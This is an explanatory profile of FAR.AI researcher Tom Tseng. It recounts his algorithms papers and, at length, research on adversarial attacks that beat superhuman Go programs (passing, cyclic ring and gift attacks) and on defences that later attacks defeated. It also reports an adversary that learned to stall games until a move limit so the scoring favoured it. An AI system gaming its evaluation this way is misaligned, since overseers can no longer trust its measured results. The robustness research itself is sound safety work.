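# Tom Tseng, Research Engineer at FAR.AI

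## From parallel algorithms to AI safety research

Tom Tseng is a research engineer at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute that researches AI safety. He is best known for studying, with colleagues, whether programs that far outplay humans at the board game Go can withstand opponents trained specifically to beat them. Before that, he designed parallel algorithms, which split work across many processors, at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, and worked as a software engineer at two companies.

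His formal title is Member of Technical Staff, which he still held in July 2026 according to FAR.AI's staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. The title is generic, and 17 of the 20 technical staff on the list have it. The institute's biography of him, *Tom Tseng*, uses the more specific "research engineer". In machine learning, a research engineer builds and runs the software that experiments depend on, from the training code to the evaluations used to check results. The job overlaps with a research scientist's. Tseng has worked on projects that other people led and is also the lead author of one of FAR.AI's Go papers.

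Chief executive Adam Gleave and president Karl Berzins co-founded FAR.AI. The institute does research and runs events and programmes for people working on AI safety. Its name appears as FAR AI in papers from 2022 and 2023.

### What adversarial robustness means

Most of Tseng's research at FAR.AI concerns adversarial robustness: how well an AI system performs when someone is deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make it fail. This differs from what an ordinary test measures. In an ordinary test, developers draw cases from some distribution $D$ of typical inputs and average the system's error $L$ over them, which gives an estimate of

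$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)].$$

Someone attacking the system does not care about typical inputs. The attacker can pick any input from the set $S$ of inputs available, so the quantity that matters is the worst case,

$$\max_{x \in S} L(x).$$

The two numbers can be very far apart. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that many image classifiers match or surpass people on ordinary pictures but remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

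In a game, the "input" is an opponent's play. Researchers train one agent, the adversary, to beat another agent, the victim, which stays unchanged. Game theorists measure the worst case by a player's exploitability, which is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain over the result of perfect play on both sides. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, but a trained adversary provides a lower bound. If the adversary wins, the weakness is real, but if it loses, it is often hard to tell whether the victim is robust or the search was too weak.

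The same difficulty affects the testing of defences. Suppose a developer learns of an attack and trains the system on examples of it until the attack stops working. Testing against that fixed attack shows only that the developer has blocked it. A harder test uses a new attack that researchers train from scratch or fine-tune against the defended system. A defence that passes the first test can still fail this one, and a real attacker has no reason to keep using the original attack.

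### Algorithms at Carnegie Mellon and MIT

In his early research at Carnegie Mellon, where he earned his bachelor's degree, Tseng worked on forests, which in mathematics are collections of trees, or networks without loops. *Batch-Parallel Euler Tour Trees* (Tseng, Dhulipala and Blelloch, 2018) addresses a classic problem from Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan. A program has to keep track of a forest as edges are added and removed, and be able to determine at any moment whether two vertices (the points that edges connect) belong to the same tree. Recomputing everything after each change is far too slow on a large forest. Several existing data structures avoided this, but nearly all processed one change at a time.

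An Euler tour tree is arguably the simplest of these structures. It represents each tree as a sequence, so the program can update the trees by cutting and joining sequences. The sequence records a walk that crosses every edge once in each direction, listing each vertex once and every crossing. If *a* is joined to *b* and *b* to *c*, the sequence is *a, ab, b, bc, c, cb, ba*. The walk ends back at *a*, so the sequence forms a ring. To delete the edge between *b* and *c*, the program removes *bc* and *cb*, then makes one ring from *c*, which lay between them, and another from the rest. Adding an edge reverses this process. Two vertices are in the same tree exactly when they are in the same ring.

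Programmers usually store such sequences in balanced binary trees, which are difficult to cut and join in parallel. Tseng and his co-authors used skip lists instead. A skip list is a linked list with extra levels above it. Every element is on the bottom level, and each higher level contains a random fraction of the elements on the level below. A search starts on the top level, where it can skip many elements at a time, and moves down as it nears its target. Each element's height is random and independent of the others, so the list doesn't need rebalancing after a change, and many processors can make joins (or, in a separate phase, cuts) at the same time.

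For a batch of $k$ updates to a forest of $n$ vertices, the method takes $O(k\log(1+n/k))$ expected work, meaning total operations. Its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence, is $O(\log n)$ with high probability. Making the same updates one by one on a standard structure takes $O(k\log n)$ work. Batching takes less because each upper level of the skip list stores summaries of the stretches below it, such as the number of elements, and when many changes fall within one stretch, the algorithm corrects its summary once rather than once per change. With a million vertices and a batch of 100,000 updates, $\log_2(1+n/k)$ is about 3.5 and $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so each update takes about a sixth as much work, ignoring constant factors.

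Tseng and colleagues tested their new structures on 72 cores with large batches and measured speedups of 67 to 96 times over the same code on a single thread. Speedups above 72 are possible because hyper-threading lets one core run two threads. The structures also easily beat the fastest sequential alternatives. Unlike some rivals, however, Euler tour trees cannot answer questions about the path between two vertices.

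At MIT, Tseng worked on graph clustering, which sorts the vertices of a network into groups with many edges inside each group and few between groups. In his September 2020 master's thesis under Julian Shun, *Parallel index-based structural graph clustering and its approximations*, he sped up a well-known clustering method called SCAN. Tseng, Dhulipala and Shun presented the work at SIGMOD, a database conference, in 2021 as *Parallel Index-Based Structural Graph Clustering and Its Approximation*.

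SCAN treats two adjacent vertices as similar if they have mostly the same neighbours. Write $N(v)$ for the set containing $v$ and all its neighbours. The similarity of $u$ and $v$ is then

$$\sigma(u,v) = \frac{|N(u)\cap N(v)|}{\sqrt{|N(u)|}\sqrt{|N(v)|}}.$$

For instance, if $N(5)=\{4,5,6\}$ and $N(6)=\{5,6,7,8\}$, the two sets share two members and the similarity is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58. The user chooses a threshold $\varepsilon$ for how similar two vertices must be. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.6, vertices 5 and 6 would fall just below the threshold. The user also chooses a number $\mu$ for how many similar neighbours a vertex needs to count as the core of a cluster. Clusters grow outwards from the cores.

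Good values of $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ are hard to guess, so people run SCAN repeatedly with different settings. An existing sequential method, GS\*-Index, computes all the similarities once and stores them in sorted lists, so a query with new settings has to read only the top part of each list. Tseng parallelised both the building of this index and the queries. On a 48-core machine, his version built the index 50 to 151 times faster than GS\*-Index did, on graphs of up to 1.8 billion edges, and answered queries 5 to 32 times faster. These figures are not comparable with the 67- to 96-fold speedups of the Euler tour trees, because they are measured against somebody else's program. Parallelism alone could not produce a 151-fold gain on 48 cores with two threads each, and Tseng's code was faster than GS\*-Index even on one thread.

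In the thesis, Tseng also tried approximating the similarities, since computing them is the slowest step. A technique called locality-sensitive hashing replaces each large set of neighbours with a short random sketch that is quick to compare, and similar sets tend to get matching sketches. In Tseng's experiments, this saved a meaningful amount of time on denser graphs without much loss in cluster quality.

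Tseng, Dhulipala and Shun (2022) later brought the two lines of work together in *Parallel Batch-Dynamic Minimum Spanning Forest*, which studies whether a program can keep a hierarchical clustering up to date as the graph changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with every vertex in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. If the similarity of two clusters is that of their most similar pair of members, the problem reduces to maintaining a minimum spanning forest (the set of edges with the smallest total weight that keeps connected vertices connected). Their algorithm for this builds on the Euler tour trees and handles a batch of $k$ edge changes in $O(k\log^6 n)$ expected amortised work. For three other common definitions of similarity between clusters, they proved that no such algorithm exists if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is true, because the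 time per update or query must then grow almost in proportion to $n$.

FAR.AI's biography mentions the two universities but none of these papers, so the evidence that the AI safety researcher wrote them comes from matching details. The Euler tour tree paper, by "Thomas Tseng" of Carnegie Mellon, links to code in a GitHub account named "tomtseng". Laxman Dhulipala, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote the MIT papers, which carry the name "Tom Tseng". The *Tom Tseng* profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has the same username and lists a 2023 paper on language models that Tseng contributed to while at FAR AI. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists the algorithms papers and the FAR AI papers under one person, *Tom Tseng*. Usernames can coincide and bibliographies sometimes merge people with the same name, but both degrees also match, which leaves little room for doubt.

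Tseng's time in industry is much harder to trace. FAR.AI's biography says he was a software engineer at Gather, which makes virtual spaces for online meetings, and at Cruise, a self-driving car company. It doesn't give dates or describe his duties for either job.

### Repetitive Algebra and the arrival at FAR.AI

In 2022 Tseng entered the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that ran from June to October and asked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. This would be surprising, since larger models trained on more data usually do better at almost everything. The organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that they received 99 submissions and tested them on models from several companies. They included private models to check that entrants had not simply tuned their tasks to the quirks of a public one. They judged that no entry deserved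 the $100,000 grand prize or a second prize. Tseng won one of the 11 third prizes, worth $5,000 each, for a task called Repetitive Algebra.

Each prompt in the task contains ten solved equations and then an unsolved one. In the published example, the first nine equations (73 = *a* + 34, and so on) all have the answer 39. The tenth, 5 = *c* + −30, has the answer 35. The model then has to solve −11 = *c* + −50, choosing between 39, which is correct, and 35.

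A model could do the algebra, copy the most frequent answer, or copy the most recent one. Copying the most frequent answer gives the right result, so a small model can score well without being able to solve an equation. If larger models switch to copying the most recent answer, their scores fall. The task is therefore a better test of which shortcut a model takes than of whether it can do algebra.

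Tseng conceded in his entry that such repetition is unlikely to come up naturally in maths problems. But he worried about long conversations, where a user might get the same answer many times in a row by asking the same thing in several ways or offering several pieces of evidence for one conclusion. He argued that it would be bad if this made the model more stubborn or less accurate on whatever came next.

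The results varied widely between model families. McKenzie and colleagues found inverse scaling in GPT-3, Anthropic's models and DeepMind's Gopher, where larger models relied surprisingly heavily on the last example. Meta's OPT and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 mostly either improved with size or got worse and then recovered. Google's PaLM improved with size. GPT-4, whose results arrived after the contest closed, was nearly perfect. The organisers suggested that differences in training data might explain the variation, but did not test this.

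Retests of the other winning tasks also weakened the case that inverse scaling was a lasting trend. When Jason Wei and colleagues ran all 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, performance on seven began to improve again at the largest sizes, though on some it stayed below that of the smallest models. GPT-4 did well on a logic task that many earlier models had failed, but badly on one that asked for a famous quotation with a changed ending. Repetitive Algebra is best read as a finding about how certain models of the early 2020s used the examples in their prompts, not as a firm limit on what language models can do.

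Tseng had built that test by hand, but in the Go research that followed, a learning algorithm searched for weaknesses. The 2023 paper on the contest lists him at FAR AI, but he already had that affiliation in November 2022, when Wang and colleagues released the first version of their Go paper. He was the fourth of ten authors on that version and the third author when the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. It is unclear how long before November 2022 he joined FAR AI. The spanning forest paper of May 2022 lists him at MIT, but authors often give the institution where they did the work, and he had submitted his thesis there in 2020. Neither FAR.AI's biography nor his papers explain why he moved into AI safety.

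## The attack that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin and had trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win.

Tony Wang and Adam Gleave were the lead authors. According to their FAR.AI profiles, Wang is a PhD student at MIT who studies adversarial robustness under Nir Shavit, and Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, who took his PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and previously worked at Google DeepMind. Russell is also an author of the Go paper. In 2020, Gleave and others had trained adversaries against simulated robots, but those robots were not superhuman.

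### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last of them. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked is about as good as a top-100 European player or a weak professional when it plays the moves its policy favours, without search.

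Search makes it much stronger. KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition starts from the current position and walks down the tree. Where it is KataGo's turn at position $x$, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest score

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate in the branch below $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move leading to $c$, $S$ counts the positions already in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves the search has explored little. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the tree holds 101 positions. A move with an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 80 positions below it scores about 0.66. Another with an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 10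 positions below it scores about 0.77, so the search explores that one next. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

KataGo's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is over 600 Elo points above the world's top player's, so it should win about 97% of games between them.

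The search also provides the training data. KataGo plays against itself, and the policy learns to predict the moves the search selects, while the value learns to predict who wins. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo and cut the computation for this kind of training about fiftyfold. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, another Go program that had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Volunteers have since continued the training, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train.

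### Training the adversary

Self-play can remove a program's weaknesses by repeatedly matching it against an opponent that could punish them, but that opponent is a copy of the program and tends to share its blind spots. Some idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, though real training runs have no such guarantee.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo rather than find what KataGo handles badly.

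The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can use its own policy to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Against KataGo, those predictions would be wrong. So at each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from KataGo's policy. The attacker needs a copy of KataGo to query but doesn't need to see the network's weights. In the game itself, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

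This predicts KataGo well when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of these points, which is more accurate but multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary's network begins with random weights and would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first plays an old, weak version. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary moves on to a stronger one when its win rate passes a threshold. In the longer of the two main training runs, it eventually reached the newest network, which then searched with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072.

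### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters some weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but its network estimates the chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. These games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go under which an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory doesn't count. Over 250 games, the network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86 one move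 later.

Two people would normally agree to remove the scattered stones before counting, and KataGo would win. KataGo had trained on the rules used here, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make it follow human conventions, so it lost at the game it had learned. Some observers had suspected that it passed because it was following those conventions. According to the project's web page *Pass attack*, this adversary wins only when KataGo is limited to about 8 visits per move. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper included only this attack, which is why its title called the programs "professional-level" and not "superhuman".

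The team then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in normal play. At 2,048 visits, KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it. The rule also introduced a new weakness, since passing is the best move in some positions.

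### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule produced a far more serious attack. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary gradually encircles the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game the team analysed, KataGo played with 1,600 visits and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set the bait around move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% for much of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

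These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary itself used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained against KataGo with the rule, so its success without the rule confirms that it was not just exploiting a side effect of the rule. With the rule, it won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Fifty games is a small sample, and the true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even the low end would be remarkable, because KataGo can take more than an hour per move at that setting on high-end consumer hardware.

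The adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of compute to generate. An earlier version, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

More search helps KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But those positions came from games against an adversary that had trained only on victims with up to 256 visits. After training on stronger victims, the adversary set deeper traps: KataGo's last chance to escape came about 8 moves before the capture on average, up from about 6. The team also tested KataGo with a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all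 five.

Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network counts liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. On a ring, the information can go all the way round, so the network could count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Such rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo had trained on few examples that would correct the mistake.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions containing a ring and changed a stone or two to break the ring while leaving the state of the game almost the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Inside the network, the change was clearest in a few channels of one late layer. This is good evidence that the ring itself matters, but it doesn't establish that double counting is the reason.

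### Exploitation rather than stronger play

The adversaries beat KataGo despite being weak Go players. Wang, a novice at Go, played two games against the cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also won both of his games against the passing adversary, each by more than 250 points. The team ran the cyclic adversary on the online Go server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

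So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs (and professionals), and amateurs beat the adversary. If a single number $s$ measured everyone's skill, the results would require

$$s_{\text{adversary}} > s_{\text{KataGo}} > s_{\text{amateur}} > s_{\text{adversary}},$$

which is impossible. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. Some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in real games as players get better, which makes a loop involving KataGo more surprising.

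The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

### Other programs and human players

Without any retraining, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman settings. The win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was again predicting its opponent's moves with the wrong network.

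A person could carry out the strategy much more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without help from a computer. The institute's profile, *Kellin Pelrine*, lists a PhD in AI from McGill University and the Quebec institute Mila, and he now leads the technical work of FAR.AI's Frontier Safety Division. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He lost the other game, included on the project's page *Human games*, because JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win after he captured the ring. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

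PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* pointed out that Pelrine "had a bit of help", since FAR AI's adversary program had found the strategy first. That is fair, and the program's role is also what makes the result informative. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it for analysis, yet as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. Once the adversary had found it, a human could learn the strategy and use it against programs the adversary had never trained against. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

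The problem therefore goes well beyond one KataGo network. Timbers and colleagues, working separately at about the same time, used a similar method to train an attack on a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapts. Their attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. It is less clear whether the replica was superhuman, because Wang and colleagues put its strength between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

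Tseng implemented and ran the transfer experiments on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The paper's contribution statement also credits him with training and running experiments with the passing rule enabled, and running many of the evaluations. The cyclic attack emerged from training with that rule, but the statement does not credit its discovery to any one person. Wang invented the adversary's search method and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project, wrote the core of the paper and suggested the curriculum of stronger victims. Nora Belrose implemented the passing rule, and Pelrine analysed the adversary's strategy and reproduced it by hand.

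### KataGo's first patch

Wu tried training KataGo on the attack in December 2022. He picked out by hand positions with rings from the adversary's games and had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. All other games started normally so that KataGo would keep its general strength.

This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, down from 100% before the patch. It lost all 50 games when KataGo had just 32 visits.

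Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the patched networks for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits (over 400 games) and 17.5% at 100,000 visits (over 40 games). The patched networks had mostly learned to resist the attack in the form they had seen. The adversary still captured rings, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side, according to the project's page *Early adversarial training*.

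The patch did increase the compute needed for the attack. The team stopped training because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising. They roughly estimated that getting above 90% at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, around eight times the compute the original adversary needed to reach 94%. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require a prohibitive amount of compute. Tseng later led the project that tested stronger defences.

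## Testing three defences for Go programs

KataGo's first patch stopped the original cyclic adversary but not a version that had trained further against the patched networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three stronger defences: more training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring attack.

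The paper first appeared in June 2024 and then in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Tseng is the lead author and, according to the contribution statement, wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. Euan McLean drafted the text and coordinated the writing. Pelrine, Wang and Gleave jointly advised the project. Pelrine also analysed the games and tried the attacks by hand, Wang set up the program's games on the Go server KGS, and Gleave managed the project.

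Tseng and colleagues chose Go because making an AI system robust looked unusually easy there. Go programs already played far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Training an image classifier to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures, but Go has no such trade-off in principle, since perfect play cannot be exploited. The cyclic attack was also an obvious first target, because people understand it well enough to teach a novice to counter it by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

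### Three definitions of robustness

It is less obvious what "robust" should mean for a Go program than for an image classifier, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill couldn't consistently and intentionally get a much better result, such as a win instead of a loss, by taking over at moments in the game picked by an imaginary all-knowing observer. The observer picks the moments so that the person doesn't have to predict the program's blunders. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits. For instance, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already doomed, which wastes moves but can happen to remove an adversary's bait.

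Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search, it can be written as

$$T_p(\pi)=\min_a\{\,C(a) : \Pr(a \text{ beats } \pi)\ge 1-p\,\},$$

where $a$ is any adversary that uses no more computation per move than $\pi$, and $C(a)$ is the cost of training it. With $p=0.1$, this is the cheapest adversary that wins 90% of its games. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on $T_p$. One limit comes for free at $p=0.5$: an attacker could repeat the program's own training and win half the games with the copy. An attack is therefore informative when it costs much less than the victim did.

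Inference-compute robustness, which the team considered more speculative, is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, compared with its results against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps less against the adversary, the program is bad at using it to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

### Training on ring positions

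After the first patch, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added new kinds of ring to its training as online players found them. The share of self-play games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network that Wang and colleagues had beaten. The original adversary could no longer beat the December network.

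To look for a different weakness, the team took an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make rings, and trained it against the new network for about 1,700 V100 GPU-days. During training, the adversary began using repetitive fights to prolong games until they reached a 900-move limit. The software then scored the board, so the adversary could benefit from positions it would have lost if play had continued. The team started counting these games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalised them more than any ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped stalling.

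The adversary eventually found what the team called the gift attack. Most Go rule sets include a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, to stop games from going on forever. In the gift attack, KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones by playing one. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids it. This gives the adversary time to revive a group that had looked dead.

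This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. The team estimates that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. The gift also would gain KataGo nothing even if those moves were allowed.

However, the attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce it by hand only when KataGo used a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed. He and his co-authors suspect that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search long enough to see the next few moves.

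Ring attacks also still worked. The team trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network further, against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December. The adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It made almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because KataGo's training had left the adversary fewer ways to win.

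In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary won 3% at 4,096 visits. But 293 GPU-days of further training produced another cyclic adversary, which makes a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when the team stopped.

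The larger ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, whereas he had needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits with the previous cyclic attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu was adding attacks to KataGo's training as people found them. Tseng and colleagues made this process systematic, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim.

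The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, a far larger share of adversarial play than in KataGo's official training. It also played whole games instead of starting from positions selected by a person. Learning this way takes more games, but it needs no Go expertise and can continue automatically.

Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even against such weak players. Each new adversary found another version of the ring. One built a very large group inside it, another let the victim invade its territory and form the ring there, and the last favoured a small diamond of stones. A person can defend against all of these in the same way, but the victims had to learn to handle them more or less one at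 a time.

The final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. So the two kinds of adversarial training left some of the same weaknesses.

This adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that an outside attacker might not have. The team therefore trained a separate adversary against only the final victim, again starting from the early copy that didn't yet make rings. It still ended up making a ring, but one containing "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally very secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. In one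 game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the victim made three of these joints by move 52, and by move 102 they were part of a large ring. At the end, the adversary threatened to cut a joint and the victim connected it, which filled the ring's last spare liberty. Capturing almost any of the loose stones nearby would have saved the ring.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. A second, separately trained adversary, which wastes its first few moves by passing, won 91% and 5%, respectively.

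Whether the defence worked therefore depends on the amount of search and the definition of robustness. The victim is clearly not human-robust, since an amateur would avoid its mistakes. Its training-compute robustness is poor at 512 visits, where an attack trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute usually wins. Its inference-compute robustness against these two adversaries is fairly good, and someone running the program could stop most of the attacks by giving it eight times as much search. The extra search would help much less against the final adversary of the nine rounds.

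The adversaries did not win mainly because of their own search. They used 600 visits to the victim's 512, but when the team cut the adversaries' visits to 64, the bamboo-joint, passing and gift adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games. The victim may still be vulnerable at high visits despite the 4% and 5% results. Both adversaries had stopped improving, but the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

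### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu suspected that KataGo's trouble with rings came from its convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero also use convolutional networks and have the same weakness, which made this explanation plausible.

A vision transformer, a design from image recognition, can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer. Nobody had trained a strong Go program built on one, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. They began with a 4-layer network, then used 8 and finally 16 layers, with total compute equivalent to 563 V100 GPU-days with efficient settings.

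Transformers were less suited to Go than convolutional networks, at least at this scale. A small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended slightly stronger than the 8-layer one. The 16-layer transformer still reached an estimated rating above the best human's at 65,536 visits. A faster but somewhat weaker setup beat the professional Yilun Yang and split two games with another, Ryan Li. Li won the first after playing the "flying dagger", a notoriously difficult opening pattern that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. The team asked him to avoid it in the second.

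The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A new version, trained against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, won 78% at 65,536 visits. The comparison program with a convolutional network was also highly vulnerable to this version, so the attack was not specific to transformers.

The transformer misjudged rings even on small boards, where distance should matter less. In one 11-by-11 position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning on average at 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered this to below 2%.

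This rules out convolution as the only cause, but a better network might still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper from Taiwan's Academia Sinica, describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Ju, Wu and colleagues started 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70% of the games and the mixed network in 24%. That is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is the test that the other defences failed.

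### How strong is the case against the defences?

Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but that new attacks keep succeeding. They think attackers currently have the advantage. The amounts of compute used in training support this, although the totals need some interpretation.

| Attack | Victim | Total cost of adversary (V100 GPU-days) | Share of victim's cost | Cost of final training against victim |
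|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| Cyclic | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| Large ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Final adversary of the nine rounds | Final victim of the nine rounds | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Bamboo joints | Final victim of the nine rounds | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
| Cyclic | Vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

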